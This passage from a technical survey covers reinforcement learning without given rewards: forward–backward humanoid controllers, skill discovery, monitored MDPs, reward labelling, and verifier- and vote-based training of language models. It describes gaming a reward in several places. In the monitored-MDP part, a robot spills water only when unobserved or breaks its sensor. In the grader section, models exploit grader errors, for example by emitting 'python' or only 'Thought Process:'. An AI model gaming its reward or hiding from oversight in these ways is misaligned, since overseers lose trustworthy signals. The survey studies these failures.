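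Training is also circular, because F describes where the policies go and the policies choose their actions using F. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence fails for this reason, and it is not known whether training converges. They tested it on a three-state world much like the two rooms, with a third action that stays at the start, and small errors remained in the visit counts and the policies after 100,000 training steps. Errors this small would hardly affect behaviour, but it is a bad sign that they persist in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

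Their alternative, one-step FB, learns visit counts only for the policy that produced the training data. In the three-state world, its errors fell below one in a million. It then chooses the best action at each step, assuming the old policy will take over afterwards, which can be short-sighted. Suppose "right" leads to a reward of 1, and "left" leads to ten doors, one of which hides a reward of 5. If the old policy picked doors at random, "left" earned 0.5 on average, so one-step FB goes right and misses the larger reward.

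In benchmarks, one-step FB often did better anyway. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 645 on average, compared with 246 for the original method. On four tasks with a two-legged walker, it scored lower, at 379 compared with 400.

### Twenty-nine hours of human movement

A humanoid that moves its joints at random mostly falls over, so it collects little useful experience. Nothing in the forward–backward method favors useful policies either, and with poor data the method tends to collapse to a few bad ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues address both problems with motion-capture recordings of people moving.

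The researchers used 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours in total, from a public collection called AMASS for training and another 990 for testing. The recordings range from a few seconds of running to several minutes of dancing or housework. They contain positions and rotations but no rewards, and they don't show which commands would make the simulated body move the same way.

Their training method, FB-CPR, works as follows:

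1. The program gives each recording a label z by averaging B over its frames.
2. The agent practises in a simulator, using labels from the recordings, from states it has already visited, and at random. Its experience trains F and B.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and a label and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the recordings and not from the agent.
4. The policy learns to maximise F · z plus a multiple of the expected discounted sum of log(D/(1 − D)).

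The last term rewards the agent for moving like the people in the recordings. It is zero when the discriminator assigns a 50% probability to the motion being the agent's, and −2.2 when it assigns 90%. Because D also depends on the label, the agent can't earn this reward by walking naturally when the label is for a dance.

### Comparison with agents trained for each task

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested FB-CPR on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and the recorded movements. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each reward and each pose with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and one for each movement with PHC, a method designed for tracking.

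| Test | Trained for each task | FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | FB-CPR, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Success rate on 50 poses | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Test movements tracked | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The smaller model therefore earned 61% of TD3's return and the larger one 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3, because its figures come from the best of five runs, while the smaller model's are averages over five runs.

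FB-CPR trained for 30 million steps, or about 12 days of simulated time. If TD3 used the same number for each reward, its 45 agents needed 1.35 billion steps in total. In Jin and colleagues' theory, preparing for every possible reward takes many times as much data as learning one. On that assumption about TD3, FB-CPR needed no more data than a single TD3 agent, but it has no comparable guarantee, and even the larger model's return was more than a quarter below TD3's.

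Fifty people also judged the agents by watching pairs of clips, one from FB-CPR and one from TD3, for each reward and each pose. On the reward tasks, they rated the two agents about equally successful, despite TD3's higher returns. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%. On the poses, FB-CPR again looked more human, but TD3 succeeded more often.

FB-CPR was rewarded for resembling the recordings and TD3 never saw them, so it is unsurprising that FB-CPR looked more human. A closer comparison would add the discriminator's reward to TD3's training. The ratings on success are more informative, and suggest that much of TD3's extra return came from behaviour that people didn't consider necessary for the task.

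FB-CPR does worst on movements that are rare in the recordings, such as those on the ground, and the humanoid it trains sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. The humanoid also senses only its own body, so it can't walk around obstacles or pick things up.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The researchers used 40 long recordings, 2.4 hours in total, from the LAFAN1 dataset. Training ran in simulation for about 192 million steps, or 44 days of simulated time. During training, they varied the robot's weight and the floor friction, added noise to its sensors and pushed it, so that it would cope with differences between the simulator and the real world.

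The physical robot could follow recorded dances, sit, crouch and walk in a given direction without further training. When the researchers added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms, the robot did both. After someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose.

The version used on the robot averaged 222 out of a possible 500 across 24 reward functions in simulation. A version with full information about its body and no random variation averaged 299. Li and colleagues did not train separate agents on these rewards, so we can't tell from these scores how much return the robot loses by being told its tasks only after training.

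They did compare its tracking with that of GMT, a controller trained specifically to follow movements. On recordings BFM-Zero had not seen, its error was 1.03 and GMT's was 1.91. BFM-Zero had trained on 200 million samples, and GMT on 6.8 billion. But GMT struggles with getting up from the floor and other movements on the ground, which raised its error considerably. The comparison is therefore better evidence that BFM-Zero can handle a wide range of movements than that it follows each one more precisely.

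On six movements, the physical robot's average error was 1.14, 42% higher than in simulation. Li and colleagues describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians per joint, but they get this figure by dividing by 29, the number of joints. Because the error is the square root of the summed squares of the joint errors, it should be divided by the square root of 29, which gives a typical error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 degrees in simulation.

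As the number of dimensions, d, rose from 32 to 512, the average score on rewards rose from 214 to 307, but at 1,024 it fell to 252. On several tasks where the largest model did badly, the researchers searched for a better z by trying candidates in the simulator, and with the z they found, the model matched or beat smaller ones. The model had evidently learned suitable policies for those tasks, but the formula for z_r had not selected them.

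### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery, the other main approach, learns a collection of distinct behaviours instead of a compressed table of visits. In Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues' *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), the agent learns skills that lead it to different states. The objective is to maximise the mutual information between the skill z and the states s that the agent visits:

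I(s; z) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)].

This measures how much the state reveals about which skill the agent is using. A second network learns to guess the skill from the state, and its estimate q(z | s) replaces the unknown p(z | s). The agent receives log q(z | s) − log p(z) as its reward at each step.

Suppose an agent in the two-room world has two equally likely skills. If both go left, the network can't distinguish them, so it assigns each a probability of 0.5, and the reward is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0. If one goes left and the other right, the network can identify the skill from the room, and the reward is log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69 per step. The agent therefore learns to reach both rooms, although the designer specified no reward for reaching either.

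Simulated robots learned to walk and jump from this reward alone. In several benchmark environments, one of the skills solved the standard task, although the agent had never received that task's reward. A designer can try each skill on a new reward and keep the best, or use a skill as the starting point for further training.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that trying each skill has a limit. The paper represents each policy as a point, given by the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, some corner is optimal, and each corner is optimal for some reward. Maximizing mutual information produces only skills that lie at corners, so every learned skill is the best policy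 for some reward.

But it selects very few of the corners. All the selected skills lie at the same distance from their average, measured by KL divergence. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so apart from special cases there can be at most |S| distinct skills, and asking for more only produces duplicates. There can be up to |A| to the power |S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With 20 states and three actions, that is 20 skills for up to 3.5 billion corners.

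The skills can still be a good starting point for training. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills' average distribution over states is the best possible start when an adversary will choose the reward. Their proof uses a model of learning they call "somewhat unrealistic", in which the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Real algorithms adjust the parameters of a policy and have to learn how this changes the states the agent visits.

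### Curiosity and the benchmarks of pretraining

Skill discovery uses an intrinsic reward, which a program computes from the agent's own experience. Curiosity is another intrinsic reward. A network predicts the next state, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error, so the agent seeks out situations that the network can't yet predict. As the network learns, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. But the agent can keep watching a source of pure noise indefinitely, such as a television showing static, because the network never learns to predict it.

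An intrinsic reward is mathematically a reward, and ordinary algorithms can maximise it, but it doesn't specify a task. A curious agent would get exactly the same rewards whether its designer wanted it in room L or room R, so it can't learn from them which room is the right one. Curiosity can lead an agent to behaviour that scores well under some later reward, but that reward is still needed to identify the behaviour.

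*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of pretraining, has twelve tasks in three simulated domains. Agents first train without a task reward and then adapt to each task. None of the eight leading algorithms solved the benchmark, though many made substantial progress. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal results from camera images with a method that learns a model of the environment. The paper warns that the environment is almost identical before and after the agent receives its task, which makes such a model unusually useful. A robot that trains in one building and works in another would benefit less from the model.

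More recent tests have no clear winner. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven zero-shot methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. A method called ICVF scored 619 on the walker tasks to one-step FB's 379, but only 187 on the simulated cheetah tasks to one-step FB's 378. These results compare the methods only with each other, not with an agent trained on the task's own reward.

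### What people still supply

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero need no task reward during pretraining, but they depend on a good deal of human judgement. The people recorded chose how to walk, dance and greet each other, and researchers chose which recordings to keep. Tirinzoni and colleagues left out movements that involve objects, such as stepping onto a box.

The choice of recordings affects which tasks the agent can do. When Li and colleagues replaced their 2.4 hours of LAFAN1 data with 6.5 hours from AMASS, performance on the reward tasks fell. They suggest that the LAFAN1 movements are closer to most of the test tasks. A designer who picks recordings is therefore making assumptions, perhaps unintentionally, about what the robot will be used for.

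BFM-Zero also has a handwritten reward in the ordinary sense. It penalises the robot for six things, with a weight for each:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reaching the limit of a joint | −10 |
| Rolling the ankle | −4 |
| Slipping feet | −2 |
| Touching its own body | −1 |
| Badly angled feet | −0.4 |
| Abrupt changes of action | −0.1 |

Without these penalties, the physical robot became highly unstable. In simulation the scores barely changed, and some improved, so the researchers could not have found the problem from the benchmark. The penalties apply to every task, so they take less work per task than writing a separate reward for each, but somebody still had to write them and test them on a robot.

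A user then has to state the task, and the recordings make this easier because the reward can be simpler. An agent trained only on a reward for raising its wrists may contort itself, since the reward doesn't depend on posture. Meta Motivo tends to stand as a person would, because it also learned from the recordings. This tendency to imitate people is a disadvantage when the task requires something that nobody in the recordings did.

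*OMG* (2026), a later system for humanoid robots, treats the instruction as a separate problem. It turns language, audio or a person's movements into a reference movement for the robot to follow, so the user doesn't have to write a formula based on joint positions and speeds.

Even a written reward has to be turned into a vector, which BFM-Zero does by averaging over 400,000 states. The result depends on which states it uses. States from the human recordings produced better walking, while states from the agent's own practice produced better crouching and turning. With a small sample, the same reward can produce noticeably different policies, and a few of the policies for standing in place performed very badly.

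Still, pretraining makes trial and error much faster. Meta Motivo takes about 12 seconds to evaluate a reward on recorded states, compute z and act for one ten-second episode. At that rate, a designer could try 40 candidate rewards in eight minutes, whereas Eureka has to train an agent on each candidate. But if the humanoid does badly, either the reward is wrong or the model can't produce the behavior that the reward favors. The designer may have to train a separate agent on that reward to find out which.

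## Agents that see their reward only some of the time

A household robot's owner might praise it for cleaning the dishes and scold it for spilling water. When the owner is out, nobody reacts, but spilling water is just as bad. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a model in which every action has a reward but the agent doesn't always see it. The agent has to work out when feedback is worth seeking and how to behave without it.

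### The environment and the monitor

A monitored MDP links two processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP. The monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward, has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions, such as calling the owner. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent observes the states of the environment and the monitor, and picks an action for each.
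2. The environment produces a reward, r^E. The monitor produces its own reward, r^M, which is often a cost, such as battery power.
3. The agent sees r^M. In place of r^E, it sees either a number or a blank, written ⊥.
4. Both processes move to their next states. The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent does in the environment, because the robot may have to enter a room with a camera.

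The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of r^E + r^M, including every r^E that it does not observe. The monitor affects what the agent observes about the rewards but does not change r^E itself.

A designer could instead treat the owner's reaction as a delayed reward that arrives when the owner comes home and finds the floor wet. But that reward would depend on what happened hours earlier, so the state would have to include a record of every spill.

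### The price of one look

In the simplest case, the agent can choose to observe any reward, but each observation incurs a fixed penalty. The agent receives the reward whether or not it observes it, and tries to maximise total reward minus total penalties. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem, with clinical trials as one motivation, since measuring how a patient is doing can require expensive tests.

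Suppose an agent has 11 pulls left and two options. One is known to give a reward of 0.5 per pull. The other gives either 0 on every pull or 1 on every pull, with equal probability. If the agent never observes its reward, both options average 0.5 per pull, so the expected total reward is 5.5.

If the agent tries the unknown option and gives up c in reward to see the result, it expects 0.5 from that pull. It then has 10 pulls left and knows which option is better. Half the time the unknown option gives a reward of 1, and the agent collects 10 from the remaining pulls. Otherwise it switches to the known option and collects 5. The expected total is 0.5 + 7.5 − c = 8 − c, which is more than 5.5 if c is below 2.5.

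A look at the reward is worth less if the agent waits. With 10 pulls left, it is worth only 2.25, because the agent has one fewer pull to use what it learns. Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't look knows nothing new at the next step and has less time to use what a look would reveal. In a repeated choice among fixed options, the best strategy is therefore to look for a while and then stop for good.

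When rewards are noisy, one observation rarely shows which option is better, and it is harder to decide when to stop observing. Suppose the unknown option gives a reward of 1 (a success) or 0 at random, and every success rate was equally likely at the start. After two successes in eight observations, the estimated rate is 0.3. Another success would raise it only to 0.36, still below 0.5, so an agent that values observations one at a time would not give up any reward for another. Five successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.53, however, and change the agent's choice. Valuing observations one at a time can therefore make the agent stop too early.

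Krueger and colleagues' agent instead estimates how many reward observations it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It keeps observing rewards as long as the cost of that many observations is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to an option now. In simulations with 10,000 pulls, this rule never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance held up better when the cost changed.

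Learning is also slower in the worst case when each observation of a reward brings a deduction from the agent's total. Over n pulls, the loss compared with always choosing the best option grows as n^(2/3), rather than n^(1/2) when there is no deduction. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million pulls is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. Choosing the slightly worse one loses almost no reward, but the agent takes the full deduction for every observation it needs to tell them apart.

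In an MDP, some rewards are never worth the penalty for observing them. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a reward for being there can't affect which policy is best. The agent can also observe transitions without penalty, and may do better to learn how the environment works before observing any rewards. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which the state includes the agent's beliefs, so that planning can account for what the agent would learn.

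### A button that looks wasteful

In a monitored MDP, the agent may need to take several actions before it can see rewards. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button that turns monitoring on, and it receives a penalty for every step with monitoring on. The best policy is to collect the large coin with monitoring off, but the agent can't discover this without pushing the button at least once.

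Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1, the large coin is worth 1, and each step with monitoring on subtracts 0.2. An agent that treats blanks as zero will value both coins at zero when monitoring is off. With monitoring on, it will value the large coin at 0.8 at most. The agent therefore learns to turn monitoring on every time, although it would receive the full 1 for the large coin with monitoring off.

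Treating unobserved rewards as zero is worse when those rewards are negative. If a spill counts as −1 in front of the owner and 0 otherwise, the robot can improve its apparent score by spilling water only when alone, or by breaking the sensor.

Optimism, which Zhang and colleagues' UCBZero uses to explore, fails for a different reason. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates and lowers them only when it sees a smaller reward than it expected. Suppose it expects 1 from either coin, its discount is 0.99, and the small coin is one step to the left while the large coin is five steps away. The small coin then seems worth 1 and the large coin 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, so the agent goes left. It sees a blank instead of the reward, so it keeps its estimate and goes left every time. It also won't give up reward to push the button, because it already expects the maximum from both coins.

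Adding more visible rewards doesn't necessarily help, which is one way the problem differs from sparse reward. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty square gives a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

The problem also differs from one with a hidden state, where the agent is unsure of its situation but still sees its rewards. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) studies agents that have to guess missing parts of the state, and assumes that every reward is visible. The agent in the corridor observes its exact position but not the reward it has earned.

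### Exploring without relying on the reward

Parisi and colleagues replace each missing reward with an estimate based on the rewards the agent has seen for the same environment state and action. Estimates from monitored steps also apply to unmonitored ones because the monitor doesn't affect r^E. But their accuracy depends on how well the agent explores, and an agent that never pushes the button sees no rewards to base them on.

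Their algorithm therefore explores without using rewards. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and makes the least-tried combination the target. If the target has fewer than about log t visits after t steps, the agent goes there; otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. A threshold set by the designer scales log t up or down. The required number of visits grows slowly, from about 9 after 10,000 steps to 14 after a million, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

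The agent learns to reach a target by using an artificial reward for getting there, as in Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration. The agent can always see this reward.

Parisi and colleagues tested the algorithm on small grids with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Some grids also had quicksand, toxic clouds or a current that pushed the agent back. They compared full visibility with five monitors:

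- One hides each positive or negative reward half of the time.
- One shows the reward whenever the agent pays 0.2 to ask.
- One shows rewards while a button is on, at 0.2 per step.
- One has several experts who charge 0.2 to answer, with a random one available at any time.
- One requires a correct sequence of actions costing 0.2 each, and a mistake sends the agent back to the start of the sequence.

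The five rival methods included optimism, random exploration and bonuses for rarely tried actions. When every reward was visible, they learned fairly quickly, and optimism was the best method if each action always had the same outcome. But optimism settled on a poor policy even when rewards were simply hidden at random. Across 100 runs per setting, only the new algorithm found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor. All the methods used the same kind of estimate for hidden rewards, so the experiment is good evidence that the new algorithm did better because of how it explored.

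The algorithm's guarantee holds only if the agent can reach every combination repeatedly and can see each reward under at least some circumstances. The algorithm also sends the agent into toxic clouds as deliberately as it sends it anywhere else, which is acceptable on a simulated grid but not for a household robot.

### Rewards that stay hidden

An agent may never see some of its rewards, for example because a camera doesn't cover the whole house or the owner is never home in the evening. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that can move up to reach gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach either a snake or a treasure chest. The treasure is worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see the result of going left. However often it tries, it can't learn which of the two is there, so it can't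 tell whether going left or up is better.

A monitored MDP is solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. Otherwise it is unsolvable, as in this example. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal for some such reward function, as when the agent never sees any reward. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a single reward that is never visible makes the problem unsolvable. The two definitions give different results when the hidden reward couldn't change the best policy. For example, if no reward can exceed 1 and the agent can already see how to earn 1 at every step, doing so is optimal whatever the hidden reward is.

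For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value. In the example, the agent assumes there is a snake on the left and takes the gold.

This rule ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. If the designer is 95% sure that the treasure is on the left, going left is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average, which is more than the gold, but the agent still takes the gold. The designer also has to supply the lowest possible reward, and a lower figure makes the agent avoid more options.

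An agent that assumes the worst about every reward it hasn't seen may give up on some that are merely hard to see. The algorithm in the paper, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore uses two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen, but adds bonuses for other things it is unsure about. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see new rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the program puts the chance of seeing it on the next attempt at no more than

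1 − exp(−β/n),

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, this limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after 10 and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear. In the experiments, the number of "observe" episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

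SAH / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, leaving out logarithms. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions of the environment and monitor combined, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the agent sees a reward in only 5% of attempts, the bound is 20 times higher than if it always sees it. They also prove, for a simpler problem, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound itself is far too large to be a practical guide. With a discount of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion.

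Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Parisi and colleagues' algorithm on 43 of 48 small benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. On a grid with permanently hidden rewards, it learned the minimax-optimal policy even when monitoring revealed the visible rewards only 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps when the researchers specified in advance how the monitor worked.

The test with permanently hidden rewards favoured pessimism because those rewards were −10, the lowest possible value. If the squares had been harmless, the agent would have avoided them unnecessarily. The older algorithm kept visiting these squares because it started with random estimates of their rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also eventually learn the right policy if it started with pessimistic estimates.

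### Watering plants in an unmonitored room

These algorithms keep a separate count for each state, so they can't apply what they learn in one state to another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks. In the paper, a simulated robot looks after eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The grid has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, too many for a table.

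In the first experiment, the robot could check the reward for a step at a penalty of 0.2. One network learned to predict rewards from those the robot had seen, and a second used the predictions to learn which actions to take. This robot soon stopped checking and watered the plants well. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero checked at every step. One that discarded steps with unseen rewards checked whenever it watered a plant, because it learned only from steps whose rewards it had seen.

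In the second experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since watering plants on the right might be harmful. The network generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right, and the robot scored almost equally well on both sides.

The same assumption failed when the researchers added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although the program encoded cacti differently from other plants.

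To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The predictions of such networks tend to agree for familiar plants and differ for new ones. The training program repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy using the network that gave that policy the lowest score. This time the left half contained cacti, so the robot could learn about them, and the right half also contained new kinds of plants.

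| Plant | Waterings per episode, one network | With the cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | about 4.2 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | about 4.8 |
| New kind that the single network watered most | 4.01 | about 0.8 |

The cautious robot watered familiar plants more and new ones much less. The figure of 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02, and the single network hardly ever watered the other new kinds anyway. Caution also has a drawback, because a new plant that needed water would not get it.

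This is the most complex monitored environment in these papers, but it is still a toy problem. A simple rule determines when rewards appear, and any reward that appears is correct. Real supervisors make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' raters, for example, thought a robot was grasping an object when it only seemed to be. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave tests in industrial automation and robotics to future work.

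### Which states to label

When an agent's experience is already recorded, someone can label any recorded state with its reward without the agent having to revisit it. But labeling more than a few states may be too slow or expensive. In drug discovery, for example, a program can propose billions of molecules, but testing one takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose the states to label under a fixed budget.

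They compared several rules for choosing which states to label. One favours states that appear often in the recordings, and another picks states at random. A third, called guided sampling, starts with common states and gradually shifts towards states that lead to the most valuable one found so far. The table gives the average return on four small tasks when half of the states have labels. The last column gives the return for the best possible choice of that many states.

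| Task | Common states | Random states | Guided | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 15.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| Two rooms | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cliff walk | −166 | −1,236 | −133 | −75 |

No rule performed best in every task. In the two-room task, the recordings seldom include the states that connect the rooms, so a rule that favours common states misses some of the most important ones. Random choice does better there but fails badly on the cliff walk.

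Chaudhari and colleagues replace missing rewards with zero or with the lowest possible reward. With zero, an unlabelled cliff looks harmless, which is the same mistake as treating a blank as zero in a monitored MDP. The best choices of states to label avoid this by including dangerous states early. They also include states on the best paths and, when actions have uncertain results, states from which the agent can return to those paths.

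Checking every possible choice of states to label is impractical. With 50 states and 25 labels, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ choices, which would take about 120,000 years to check at 2,000 per minute (Chaudhari and colleagues say a million). A greedy search adds one state at a time, always the one that most improves the trained policy. It needs at most 1,250 checks and came close to the best choice on the small tasks.

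However, each check requires training a policy and measuring its true return. The one-at-a-time method therefore helps only if whole policies are easy to score while labels for individual states are scarce. This is true in the study's small tasks and simplified Atari games, where the program already contains the true reward. In drug discovery, scoring a policy would mean testing the molecules it proposes, which is the expense that the labelling budget was meant to limit.

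## Language models trained without a way to check their answers

A language model generating text acts in an MDP without a reward (MDP\R). The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Sun and van der Schaar give the example prompt "The color of the sky". The model might add "is" and then "blue", and the episode ends when it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. A developer can return to any earlier state and have the model continue differently, which is rarely possible with a robot. But nothing in this process shows whether "blue" was a better choice than "green".

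Even choosing the discount factor γ involves a judgement about what makes a good answer. Without discounting, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens earns the same reward as one of 300. A γ of 0.999 leaves 74% of the reward for the short answer and almost none for the long one.

### Answer keys and unit tests

Training on mathematics and programming advanced quickly because developers could reward answers without having people read them. Many maths problems have an answer key, and many programming tasks have tests that a correct program must pass. A verifier compares the model's answer with the key, or runs the tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1 with making this approach popular. DeepSeek-R1's developers combined these rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

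In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of four answers is correct, its A is 1.73 and the other three each have an A of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

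Sun and van der Schaar point out that most tasks have no such rule. No program can check whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good. Even booking a flight online can be hard to check, because a website may accept a form without indicating whether each field was filled in correctly, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. Developers can fit a reward model to human comparisons, as in the backflip experiment, or look for a substitute that needs less human work.

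### What graders get wrong, and what they cost

Verifiers make mistakes too, even in mathematics. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several kinds of grader. MATH-500, in the first two rows, is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Grader and test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
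|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak language model, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The useful part of the reward is the gap between how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. On MATH-500, this gap is 89.6 percentage points for the rule-based checker and 50.2 for the language model. But rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, recognising only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

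Training can still work when a grader makes many random errors, but not for every model. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In another, the grader was a language model that tended to accept phrases that usually open reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A grader's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen in training.

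Better grading can require little extra computing time. One method has a small language model recheck every answer that the rule-based checker rejects. This makes each training step 6% longer and raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another combination of rules and a model adds 25.7% to training time for a gain of 2.3 points. An automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests for $3.60, or 40 cents per repaired task.

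These figures exclude the work of writing the problems, answer keys and tests. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that mathematics needs experts to write solutions, and programming needs thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. For agents that use websites and tools, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* lists costly interaction, unreliable rewards and complex infrastructure as obstacles. It proposes having a model generate both the environment's responses and the feedback. This reduces the need for interaction with real environments, but the feedback is only as reliable as the model that produces it.

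### Voting among the model's own answers

The simplest substitute for an answer key is the model's most common answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have a model write 64 answers to each question and treat the most frequent one, y, as the label. The reward for an answer ŷ is

R(ŷ, y) = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers, then takes a new vote among the improved model's answers. It is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the training questions can be the same ones the model will be tested on.

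Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model votes with five independent samples. If each is right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

If a model independently answers a yes-or-no question five times, with a 0.4 probability of being right each time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Suppose each round of training changes the model's probability of being right to that of the majority vote. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.68, 0.81 and 0.95. One that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.32, 0.19 and 0.05, so training makes it almost certain of the wrong answer. The votes look the same in both cases, with a growing majority for one answer.

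*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting also discards information. A vote of 33 to 31 produces the same label as one of 60 to 4. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

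Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found large improvements in most of the models they tried. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, an American school competition with much harder problems.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | After | MATH-500, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
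| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 | 0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

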